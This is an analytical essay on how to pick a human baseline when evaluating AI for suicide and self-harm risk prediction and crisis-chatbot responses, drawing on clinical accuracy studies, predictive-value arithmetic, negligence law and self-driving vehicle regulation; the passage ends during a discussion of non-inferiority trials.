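# Choosing the human baseline when judging AI on tasks where experts also fail

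## The question and the measures it uses

Developers, hospitals and regulators often judge an AI system against a human baseline, which is how well experts do the same task. They call the system safe enough if it does at least as well. The result is easy to interpret when experts are reliable, but when they often fail, it is much less clear what a system has achieved by matching or even beating them. Predicting which patients will harm themselves or attempt suicide is one such task, and researchers have measured both clinicians and algorithms on it.

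### Ten thousand patients

Of 10,000 patients who go home after hospital treatment for self-harm (deliberate injury to oneself, whatever the purpose), 1,600 (16%) harm themselves again and return to hospital within a year, and 8,400 do not. On the day of discharge, nobody knows which patients will return, but the hospital wants to identify those at high risk so that it can offer them more care.

Suppose that clinicians do the sorting by their own judgement, without a formula. Then suppose that an AI system sorts the same patients.

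| | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and came back | 496 | 800 |
| Flagged, and did not come back | 1,260 | 420 |
| Not flagged, and came back | 1,104 | 800 |
| Not flagged, and did not come back | 7,140 | 7,980 |

The AI in this example is invented. The figures in the clinicians' column are calculated from real error rates, which *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) pooled from eight evaluations. The 16% comes from *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which took it from earlier research on this group of patients.

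The AI does better on every line. It raises 840 fewer false alarms and finds 304 more of the people who will come back, but it still misses 800 of those people, which is half. A hospital could truthfully say from these numbers that its new system outperforms its clinicians, and a critic could use the same numbers to reply, also truthfully, that the system misses half the patients who go on to self-harm.

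### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A method's sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom it flagged beforehand. The clinicians flagged 496 of the 1,600 people with the outcome, so their sensitivity is 31%, while the AI's is 50%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the method did not flag. The clinicians' specificity is 85% (7,140 of 8,400), and the AI's is 95%.

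Both measures start from people whose fate is already known. A clinician with a flagged patient in the room needs the reverse: given the flag, how likely is it that this person will come back? That is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. The clinicians flagged 1,756 people in all and were right about 496, a PPV of 28%. The AI was right about 800 of 1,220, or 66%. (Woodford and colleagues give a PPV of 22% for clinicians. They pooled that figure separately from the individual studies, whereas the 28% is what their sensitivity and specificity imply for a group in which 16% come back.)

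A PPV is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of the whole group in whom the outcome occurs. Of the 10,000 patients, 16% return. The figure rises to 28% among patients the clinicians flag and 66% among those the AI flags. The absence of a flag changes the estimate less. Among patients the clinicians do not flag, 13% still return, only slightly below the base rate. Among those the AI does not flag, 9% return.

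For methods that give each patient a score, researchers also report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a patient drawn at random from the 1,600 who came back had a higher score than one drawn at random from the 8,400 who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Turning scores into flags requires a cutoff, and lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC summarises the ranking across every possible cutoff, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to performance at the one cutoff a hospital uses. When Spittal and colleagues pooled cohort studies of real machine-learning models for self-harm, they found an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95%. The invented AI is therefore only slightly better than existing models, and a model can rank patients fairly well while its flags miss more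 than half of those who come back.

### What happens when the outcome is rare

Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC contain no base rate. PPV does:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If the same AI, with its 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, were used to predict death by suicide within a year in the general population, its PPV would fall from 66% to 0.1%, even though its error rates stayed the same. Spittal and colleagues put the base rate there at 0.01%, so among a million people, 100 will die by suicide. The AI flags 50 of them, but it also flags 5% of the remaining 999,900, which is 49,995 people. Only 50 of the roughly 50,000 flags are right.

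The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the number by which a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome. It is 10 for the AI and about 2 for the clinicians. In the discharged patients, the odds start at 16 to 84, and a flag from the AI raises them to 160 to 84, a probability of 66%. In the general population, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same flag raises them to 10 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.1%.

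The table applies the two likelihood ratios to six groups. The base rates and the AI's column come from Spittal and colleagues, who calculated positive predictive values (PPVs) for a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10. The clinicians' column uses the same calculation with the clinicians' ratio of 2.07. This assumes that clinicians would be as accurate with everyone else as they are with patients treated for self-harm, which is doubtful, but the pattern does not depend on it.

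| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV, clinicians | PPV, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 3.1% | 13.2% |
| Suicide after discharge for self-harm | 2.0% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 12.6% | 41.0% |
| Self-harm after discharge for self-harm | 16% | 28.2% | 65.6% |

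Woodford and colleagues credit Rosen (1954) with observing that low prevalence limits PPV, and they stress that this limit does not depend on the method of prediction. That is true of every method built so far, though a perfect predictor would have a PPV of 100% at any base rate. For half of all flags to be right in the general population, a method would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. At a sensitivity of 50%, that allows one false alarm for every 20,000 people who will not die by suicide. The pooled likelihood ratios in the 2025 review range from 6.5 to 9.9. The same calculation applies to a person, a checklist and a neural network, so a low PPV on a rare outcome is weak evidence that the predictor is bad.

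The base rate also depends on how long a study follows patients and how it selects them. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of people harm themselves within a year and 2.1% within four weeks. The shorter period matters more to a ward deciding whom to call next week, and at the four-week rate the invented AI's PPV would be about 18% instead of 41%. Some researchers assemble a sample with equal numbers of people who did and did not self-harm, which fixes the base rate at 50% and would give the same AI a PPV of 91%. Spittal and colleagues warn that the high predictive values in some published studies may be artefacts of this design. PPVs from different studies, or from an AI and a clinician, are therefore safe to compare only when they come from the same mix of patients over the same period.

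### Predicting an event and responding to a person

Everything so far concerns predicting who will later self-harm. After a year, hospital records show who did. This check is flawed because clinicians treat the people they flag, and successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Even so, whether someone self-harmed does not depend on the evaluators' judgment.

A chatbot faces a different problem when a user writes that life no longer seems worth living. This is a response task, in which the chatbot has to decide whether to ask directly about suicide, how urgently to steer the person towards human help, and when to keep listening. Most current safety tests of chatbots in this area test responses, and they are quite unlike the case of the 10,000 patients.

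One of the largest of these benchmarks is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 configurations of language models. Each configuration held conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients, based on 200 written cases. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts against a rubric that included whether the model recognised the risk and asked the questions needed to understand it. The most common rating on each item became the correct answer, after a review of ties and discrepancies. A separate language model then applied the rubric to the remaining transcripts, and it matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items. This is good evidence that the automated judge applies the clinicians' standard, but it cannot show that conversations meeting that standard leave people safer. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench rates how a model handles risk during the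 conversation, does not try to predict later suicide attempts, and did not measure whether anyone sought help or got better.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) built its reference in much the same way for another test, VERA-MH. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and the rating that at least two of them gave counted as correct.

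Neither of these tests can follow users up to see how a reply affected them, because a language model plays the user in both. Real users could be followed up, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consequences of a reply unfold over months and years, long after the evaluation, and that the same reply may help one user and harm another for reasons no rater can see in the text. A follow-up would also show only what happened after the reply the user received, not what would have happened after a different one. Similarly, a court that detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done on bail, which *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example of an outcome that is unknowable in principle.

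A trial that randomly assigned people to different systems could avoid much of this problem, and Vowels and colleagues call for studies of outcomes in working services. Until researchers run such studies, attempts to connect a benchmark score with harm rely on modelling. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tried this for American teenagers by multiplying the rate of poor replies by estimates of how many teenagers ask chatbots for mental-health advice, how common each problem is and how severe it is. They describe the result as an aid to setting priorities, not an estimate of observed clinical outcomes.

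An AI system can outperform clinicians on a prediction task, because their predictions are checked against the records. But clinicians usually write the answer key for a response task, and in that case the system can do no better than agree with them.

### How a score becomes a verdict

The AI's sensitivity of 50% is a pass when compared with clinicians who find 31% of cases. The same result is a fail if the hospital has a rule that no screening system may miss more than one patient in five. A comparator is what a system's performance is judged against, which can be a person, a tool, a fixed number or the situation without the AI. An evaluation without a comparator produces a score but can't show whether that score is good enough.

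An AI system can broadly be judged by a relative standard or an absolute threshold. It meets a relative standard if it does at least as well as a stated group of people, and an absolute threshold only if its errors or harms stay below a fixed level, regardless of how well people do. *MARIA*, a framework for deciding whether an AI system should replace an existing process, compares the new system with a baseline by subtracting the baseline's risk from the new system's. The baseline can be people working alone, an earlier system or no system at all. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing process carries tolerable risk, but they concede that organisations often accept such a process because it has not yet failed badly or because nothing better is available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that uses an absolute threshold and will deploy a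 model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

In ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it measures anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order in its survey of the field. This order is a safeguard, because a developer who already has the score can usually find some baseline that the system beats.

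*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should either report how people performed on the same test, with the uncertainty in that figure, or explain why they have no human comparison and justify the reference point they use instead.

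For suicide and self-harm, people have given five different answers to the question of what an AI system should be compared with:

- The AI should do at least as well as the professional who does the task now.
- The AI should do at least as well as the best statistical tool for the task, meaning a fixed rule or model that turns recorded facts into a risk score, whether or not clinicians use it.
- The AI's errors or harms should stay below a fixed limit, whatever people or other tools achieve.
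- The AI should leave people better off than they would be without it, whether the alternative is a clinician, another chatbot or nobody.
- There is nothing to compare it with, because hospitals should stop rating patients' risk of suicide and no level of accuracy would make an AI system that does so worth using.

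## How accurately clinicians predict suicide and self-harm

Choosing between these answers requires knowing how well clinicians now predict suicide and self-harm. Few studies have measured this, and their results vary with the patients, the outcome and how researchers turned a clinician's opinion into a number.

### Eight evaluations of unaided judgement

The clinicians' error rates in the 10,000-patient example came from Woodford and colleagues, who did the first meta-analysis (a statistical combination of separate studies) of clinicians' predictions of self-harm. They looked for studies in which clinicians sorted patients into risk groups by their own judgement and researchers then recorded who harmed themselves. They excluded studies in which clinicians used a validated scale or a hospital's own structured form. They searched up to January 2016 and found five published papers and one thesis,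 which together contained eight evaluations and 22,499 predictions. More than nine in ten of these predictions came from emergency departments in the UK.

| Clinicians and setting | Follow-up | Predictions | Flagged as high risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health professionals, UK emergency departments (medium risk counted as high) | 6 months | 8,722 | 65.8% | 85% | 38% | 22% |
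| Emergency staff, UK emergency departments | 12 months | 4,879 | 19.9% | 32% | 82% | 21% |
| Mental health professionals, UK emergency departments | 12 months | 4,377 | 10.6% | 17% | 90% | 20% |
| Mental health nurses, UK emergency departments | 12 months | 2,087 | 10.9% | 17% | 90% | 25% |
| Mental health professionals, US veterans' emergency department | 24 months | 1,560 | 12.6% | 45% | 90% | 25% |
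| Trainee psychiatrists, UK emergency departments | 12 months | 629 | 7.6% | 12% | 93% | 23% |
| Psychiatrists, Australian adolescent psychiatric hospital | 1 month | 193 | 16.6% | 26% | 85% | 25% |
| Mental health professionals, US adult psychiatric hospital | 3 months | 52 | 13.5% | 36% | 93% | 57% |

The pooled sensitivity of 31% has a wide 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 18% to 50%. The intervals are 75% to 92% for the specificity of 85% and 21% to 23% for the PPV of 22%.

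Woodford and colleagues concluded that unaided judgement is too inaccurate to decide who gets aftercare. They estimated that a minimally useful method would need a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 82% in the same patients. They also warned that large new studies could change the pooled figures. They judged that only three of the eight evaluations had a low risk of bias in how they selected patients.

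### One set of predictions, three sensitivities

The sensitivity estimate of 31% is less reliable than it looks, because the combined counts from the eight evaluations give 52%. In 3,241 predictions, the person went on to self-harm or attempt suicide, and clinicians had correctly predicted this in 1,685 of them.

The two figures come from different ways of combining the evaluations. Woodford and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that accuracy truly differs from place to place and therefore stops one large evaluation from dominating the average. Adding up the counts lets the largest evaluation dominate, and it supplied about 1,259 of the 1,685 correct flags. Its researchers had merged the medium-risk group with the high-risk group, so it flagged 65.8% of episodes, while the other seven evaluations flagged between 7.6% and 19.9% of patients. Without it, the raw sensitivity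 falls to 24%.

| Way of combining the evaluations | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-effects model, all eight | 31% | 85% | 22% |
| Raw counts, all eight | 52% | 69% | 22% |
| Raw counts, without the evaluation that counted medium risk as high | 24% | 87% | 22% |

The share of patients flagged as high risk was larger in the unusual evaluation mostly because of how researchers counted "medium" ratings. Its clinicians were probably not much more cautious than the others. In another of the British evaluations, emergency staff rated 971 patients as high risk, 2,284 as medium and 1,624 as low. Woodford and colleagues counted the medium group as low, so the flagged share was 19.9%. If they had counted it as high, the share would have been 66.7%, almost the same as in the unusual evaluation.

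An AI with a sensitivity of 50% would beat clinicians who score 24% or 31% and lose to clinicians who score 52%, although the clinicians' opinions are the same in each case. Sensitivity is therefore a usable human baseline only when specificity is reported with it. The AUC varies a little less. In *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues (2021) calculated an AUC of 0.60 from the raw counts by averaging the sensitivity and specificity, which equals the AUC when a method gives only a yes or a no. The same calculation gives 0.58 for the pooled figures and 0.56 without the unusual evaluation. All three are low, but they probably understate how well the clinicians could rank patients, because a yes-or-no split ignores the difference between medium risk and the category grouped with it.

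The published counts also seem to contain an error. For the mental health professionals in the table's third row, the flagged and unflagged groups add up to 4,377, but that evaluation followed only 3,828 patients. The extra 549 equals the number of patients who harmed themselves again, so the counts probably include those patients twice. Removing the duplicates would raise that evaluation's PPV from 20% to about 26% and barely change the overall totals.

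### Gathering information and weighing it

A much larger study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2025. Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues examined suicide risk assessments that 2,577 clinicians had recorded at 12 hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in the Boston area between July 2019 and February 2023. Nonacs (2025), in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*, summarised the results for the hospital. (The summary gives 812,114 as the number of participants, but that is the number of assessments. There were 89,957 patients, with about nine assessments each on average.)

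Clinicians followed a standard framework in each assessment, asking about risk factors, protective factors, and suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent. They then rated the patient's overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers checked which patients came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt within the next 90 days. They also trained machine-learning models on the 87 items clinicians filled in during the assessment, to see how well the same information could predict the same attempts.

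| Where the assessment took place | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC, clinicians' overall rating | AUC, model using the clinicians' recorded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient care | 0.12% | 0.77 (0.72–0.81) | 0.87 (0.83–0.90) |
| Inpatient care | 0.79% | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) |

Clinicians did best in outpatient care, where attempts were rarest, and worst in the emergency department. A likely reason is that emergency patients resemble one another more. Outpatients range from people with mild problems to people in crisis, while many of those whom emergency staff assess for suicide risk have just harmed themselves or thought about it. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, found that formulas for predicting suicide also worked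 less well among patients who had already harmed themselves. They pointed out that past self-harm, the most common factor in these formulas, cannot distinguish between patients who have all harmed themselves.

The models used only information that clinicians had recorded, yet in every setting they made roughly two-fifths fewer ranking errors than the clinicians. In the emergency department, for example, the clinicians' ratings put a patient who later attempted suicide and one who did not in the wrong order 40% of the time (counting ties as half), and the model did so 24% of the time. This suggests that the clinicians asked useful questions and recorded useful answers, but lost much of the value when they condensed the answers into one rating.

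The gap probably overstates how badly clinicians weigh evidence. Clinicians had only four labels to choose from, so they could not rank two patients with the same label, whereas a model can give almost every patient a different score. The models also had an advantage because the researchers used known outcomes to set their weights. The 0.87 in outpatient care measures clinicians and a model together, since someone has to conduct the interview and judge the answers before the model can use them, so it does not show how well an AI would do if it replaced the clinician.

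In *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025) analysed evaluations from the US health service for former military personnel, in which clinicians record 43 items and then rate the patient's acute and chronic risk as low, intermediate or high. Patients with a high acute rating died by suicide within 30 days at 3.2 times the rate of patients with a low one. After the researchers adjusted for the 43 items, the chronic rating, diagnoses and background details, the ratio fell to 1.18, which was statistically indistinguishable from no difference. Over a full year, the ratings kept some predictive value after adjustment. None of the 14 items that the evaluation treats as protective, such as social support, was clearly linked to suicide in the adjusted analysis, and Saulnier and colleagues suggest that clinicians may give such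 items too much weight.

However, combining items by formula does not always predict better than a clinician. Taylor, Steeg and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items*, used data from five English hospitals on 483 episodes of self-harm, of which 145 (30%) were followed by a repeat visit within six months. Clinicians and patients had each given a single rating, from 1 to 10, of how likely the patient was to self-harm again in that time. The clinicians' AUC was 0.74 and the patients' was 0.71, with overlapping confidence intervals. The individual items from five risk scales had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.65.

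Taylor and colleagues built a new scale from the best items, but it reached only 0.56, worse than several of those items alone. They gave five yes-or-no items equal weight and counted anyone with at least one as high risk, which flags roughly four patients in five. The Boston models used 87 items, weighted using data from nearly 90,000 patients. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a crude formula can lose information that clinicians have gathered, as a single rating can. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning on a larger sample might have done better.

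The study also found that patients' answers to a single question predicted repeat self-harm about as well as professionals did, which makes it harder to choose a single human baseline. That may not hold for everyone, because the study excluded people who were actively psychotic, medically unstable or unable to speak English.

*Predicting future suicide* (Randall, Sareen and colleagues) compared physicians' overall impressions with a simpler method, a standard classification of the suicidal thoughts and behaviour present at the visit, in 5,376 emergency psychiatric consultations at the two main hospitals in Winnipeg, Canada. For later suicide attempts, the physicians' impressions had an AUC of 0.73 (0.66 to 0.79) and the classification had 0.67. The paper concluded that the clinicians did not significantly outperform the classification. Emergency clinicians in Boston scored much lower, at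 0.60, so there is no settled human score even for one outcome in one kind of department.

### Testing single risk factors

Another meta-analysis tested individual risk factors rather than clinicians' predictions, although people often cite it as evidence that clinicians predict suicide barely better than chance. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how strongly one fact about a person, such as a diagnosis or an earlier attempt, predicts later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Kimbrel and colleagues report that the average factor multiplied the odds of a later attempt by 1.5, and that no category of factors had an AUC above 0.61 for attempts.

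In Social Work Today, Franklin said the study's main purpose was to estimate the power and accuracy of these risk factors, and noted that thousands of clinicians rely on risk-factor research every day. Clinicians who rely on weak factors can still make stronger predictions than any single factor allows, because they combine many of them. If ten independent, normally distributed factors each had an AUC of 0.61, the best combination of them would have an AUC of about 0.81. Real risk factors overlap a great deal, so the gain in practice is smaller, and clinicians may also combine them badly. Finding out how well clinicians predict therefore requires studies of clinicians. Woodford and colleagues listed seven earlier reviews of suicide prediction, including Franklin's, and noted that none covered clinicians' unaided predictions.

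Teismann, Janssen and Heering also write in *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) that Franklin's result has limited significance for practice, because no therapist would judge risk from one or two factors. They are still pessimistic about prediction by any method.

General claims about clinicians' ability to predict suicide are still common. In Healio's *Researchers create suicide risk prediction model using EHR data* (2020), the Harvard psychiatrist Jordan Smoller said that earlier studies had shown this ability to be "only slightly better than chance". That fairly summarizes the few direct measurements for deaths, but it does not hold for attempts in every setting. The Boston study, which Smoller co-authored, found an AUC of 0.77 in outpatient care.

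### Self-harm, attempts and deaths

The direct measurements of clinicians differ by outcome as well as by setting:

| Outcome | Patients | Clinicians' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm or attempt, 1 to 24 months | Eight evaluations, mostly in UK emergency departments | 0.60, from raw counts |
| Self-harm, 6 months | Five English hospitals, after self-harm | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) |
| Suicide attempt, 90 days | Boston-area hospitals | 0.77 outpatient, 0.64 inpatient, 0.60 emergency |
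| Suicide attempt | Winnipeg emergency departments | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) |
| Death by suicide | Winnipeg emergency departments | 0.55 (0.36–0.73) |
| Death by suicide, 30 days | US veterans | 0.60, from published counts |

The self-harm figures of 0.60 and 0.74 differ partly because the lower one comes from a yes-or-no split and the higher one from a ten-point scale. The evidence on suicide attempts is newer and much larger, and it shows that clinicians do better than chance in every setting, though the margin varies by setting.

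Evidence is most limited for deaths by suicide, because they are rare even among patients at raised risk. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, a study of scales rather than clinicians, followed 3,962 people for six months after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 18 died by suicide. With so few deaths, each one a method predicts or misses changes its sensitivity by more than five percentage points. One scale had a sensitivity of 78%, with a confidence interval from 52% to 94%.

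The Winnipeg result for deaths has the same weakness. Kimbrel and colleagues describe it as no better than chance, but its confidence interval ranges from clearly worse than chance to as good as the same physicians' result for attempts. Clinicians could therefore have no ability to predict death, or a fair amount.

The veterans' data are the largest on this question, with 269,374 evaluations of 153,736 patients. Suicide followed within 30 days of 144 evaluations, and clinicians had rated the acute risk as high in 24 of these, intermediate in 47 and low in 73. These counts imply an AUC of about 0.60. The chronic risk rating has a slightly higher AUC, about 0.63, for suicides within a year. Many of these patients had already screened positive, and the group's suicide rate was almost seven times that of veterans in general. As in the emergency department, clinicians were ranking people who shared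 the most obvious warning signs. Saulnier and colleagues also caution that patients with high ratings probably received more intensive care, which may have prevented some of the deaths that clinicians foresaw.

Corke and colleagues give a more favourable estimate. They pooled ten samples in which someone had judged suicide risk without a formula, and found that people judged to be at high risk had 4.7 times the odds of suicide (2.1 to 10.9). The equivalent figure for the veterans' acute rating is about 2.6. The higher estimate probably overstates clinicians' accuracy, because where a study had several risk levels, Corke and colleagues used the cutoff that gave the strongest result. They also combined ratings from medical records with ratings that researchers made without knowing who had died.

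Teismann and colleagues point out that clinicians typically need to decide whether a patient is in danger within the next hours, days or weeks, for example when considering admission. None of these studies measures that prediction, and the shortest follow-up in the studies of clinicians is about a month. About 6 in 10,000 patients die by suicide in the week after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, so a study of one-week predictions would need roughly 170,000 discharged patients to observe 100 deaths.

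## The view that AI should match the professional

When a hospital can offer extra care to only some of its patients, its clinicians currently choose which ones. The obvious baseline for an AI system is therefore the clinician whose judgement it would replace. On this view, the hospital may use the system if it chooses at least as well as the clinician.

The first argument for this relative standard is that a stricter rule can lead to more errors. Suppose the hospital in the 10,000-patient example refuses any tool that misses more than one patient in five. It would reject the AI and keep relying on its clinicians, who would miss 304 more of the patients who come back and raise 840 more false alarms than the AI. Because the rule isn't applied to the clinicians, its only effect is to keep the less accurate method in use.

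A relative standard also avoids the need to agree on how many missed patients are tolerable. Society has in a sense already settled that by licensing clinicians, letting them decide, and seldom punishing them for wrong predictions. However, few people know how often clinicians are wrong, and people have probably not accepted an error rate they have never seen. The argument also assumes that somebody must rate patients' risk, which some critics of risk assessment deny.

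### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers think that critics of AI ask more of machines than of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that this happens with explanations. Critics often complain that nobody can inspect how a neural network reaches a decision, but Zerilli and colleagues point out that this is also true of people. A loan officer can give reasons for turning down an applicant, but hunches and first impressions may have strongly influenced the decision, and people are often mistaken about their own motives. People still accept reasons that refer only to what the officer believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the same kind of explanation should be enough from an algorithm, and that critics may demand more because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Andrea Bonezzi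 of New York University and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, also suspect that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people after an automatic stability system pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing explains little. The useful explanation is that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, a design choice that the designers could have changed. People usually can't explain a human mistake at that level or rewire the brain that made it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what their algorithms decide than for what other people decide, so higher standards for algorithms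 should be the default. They add that some networks combine their inputs in ways that match no human concept, which leaves only a technical explanation. They accept that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can override the default.

Both papers are about transparency, so applying them to error rates takes a further step. Zerilli and colleagues' diagnosis applies fairly well, since someone who rejects an AI for missing half of patients may not know that clinicians miss about two-thirds. But consistency alone does not determine which standard should change. A hospital would also be consistent if it decided that neither the AI nor its clinicians were accurate enough to determine who gets aftercare, which is what Woodford and colleagues concluded about unaided clinicians.

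The argument from responsibility also applies here. A developer can retrain a model or change its cutoff for every patient at once, which a hospital cannot do with its clinicians. This is a good reason to expect developers to keep improving their systems, but a much weaker reason to withhold a system that already makes fewer errors than clinicians, because patients would be exposed to more errors during the delay.

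### How negligence law judges a clinician

Courts have long had to decide what to expect of professionals who sometimes fail. The leading English case is Bolam, from 1957. A psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. In the Bolitho case of 1997, the House of Lords added that the professional opinion must have a logical basis. Judges can therefore reject an accepted practice, though the Lords expected this to be rare.

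Under this test, a psychiatrist who assesses a patient properly and judges the risk to be low is not negligent just because the patient later dies by suicide. Skipping the assessment would fall below the standard even if the patient came to no harm, although there would then be no injury to sue over. Courts are supposed to judge what the clinician did with the information available at the time, without hindsight about the outcome.

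This gives some support to a relative standard, because it shows that a mature institution tolerates honest errors on hard tasks. But it does not provide an error rate for an AI to match. If every clinician in a country missed 69% of the patients who later harmed themselves, all of them could still meet the legal standard. And a court decides whether one person should pay for one injury, while a hospital choosing a method for 10,000 patients can and should count the total errors.

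The legal test is easier to apply to a response task than to a prediction task. Evaluators can check whether a chatbot asked about suicide and directed the user to human help, much as a court would check what a clinician did. A model that turns hospital records into a risk score does little that can be checked this way, so evaluators have to judge it mostly by its accuracy.

### Which human?

"As good as a human" can mean very different levels of performance. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used published results on technical and scientific tests to place groups of people on a single capability scale. The average person scored 0.55, a domain expert 2.54, a committee of domain experts 2.97 and a top performer 4.53. The gap between an expert and a top performer is as large as the gap between an average person and an expert. These gaps are approximate, because most groups had only two to four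 test results. Groups labeled "domain experts" also differ. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, one group scored 81% and another 70%.

For predicting self-harm, the average practitioner is the easiest baseline to measure and represents the kind of clinician most patients see. But the average includes clinicians who are exhausted or rushed, and their lapses lower the standard an AI has to match.

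It is hard to tell who the best practitioner is, though that person sounds like a more ambitious baseline. If 20 clinicians all have a true sensitivity of 31%, and each assesses 100 patients after self-harm, of whom 16 come back, there is an 84% chance that at least one clinician will flag half or more of the 16 by luck alone. A hospital that took this clinician as its baseline would be holding the AI to a lucky score, and the same clinician would probably do worse the following year.

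A panel reduces the influence of luck, but its score depends on how it votes. If three clinicians with the pooled error rates judged each patient and made independent errors, the results would be:

| Rule for flagging a patient | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician decides | 31% | 85% |
| At least two of three agree | 23% | 94% |
| Any one of three is enough | 67% | 61% |

With majority voting, more of the panel's flags are correct (the PPV rises from 28% to 42%), but the panel misses even more patients. Real clinicians share training and see the same information, so their errors would overlap and the changes would be smaller. Comparing the AI with a panel may also be unfair if the hospital would never pay for three opinions on every patient, because patients there would not get a panel anyway.

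### Careful and competent drivers

The baseline can also be an idealised practitioner, as the UK Parliament chose for self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, "Statement of safety principles", requires the responsible minister to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles whose safety is "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall than there would be without the vehicles.

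*Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft of these principles, describes how the choice came about. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had put forward three candidates:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, so the Commissions left the decision to the minister. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government's reasons are that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way and that it would go beyond the international rules now in draft. The government also argues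 that a higher standard would probably delay vehicles that might save lives, which would keep human driving in use for longer even if it is the worse method.

The government considers a careful and competent driver safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Any human driving data used for comparison should therefore adequately represent British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and obey traffic rules. The draft describes the careful and competent driver through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and sets no target for collisions. This resembles the legal standard of care, in which conduct matters more than outcomes. A numerical target would need far more driving data than early deployments can supply, and collision statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a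 vehicle.

This solution would probably work less well if we asked an AI to match a careful and competent clinician, because carelessness seems to explain much less of the failure in suicide prediction than on roads. The government reports that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, so removing the impaired and inattentive drivers should leave a much safer group. Removing inattentive clinicians would probably help less, since the emergency clinicians in the Boston study all followed a standard framework for assessing suicide risk and their ratings still had an AUC of only 0.60. An idealised clinician who asks every recommended question may still miss most of the patients who go on to self-harm, though nobody has measured how many.

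### When the professional is barely better than chance

Drug regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. When an effective drug exists, giving some patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether any shortfall in the new drug's effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. If it is, researchers infer that the new drug works too.

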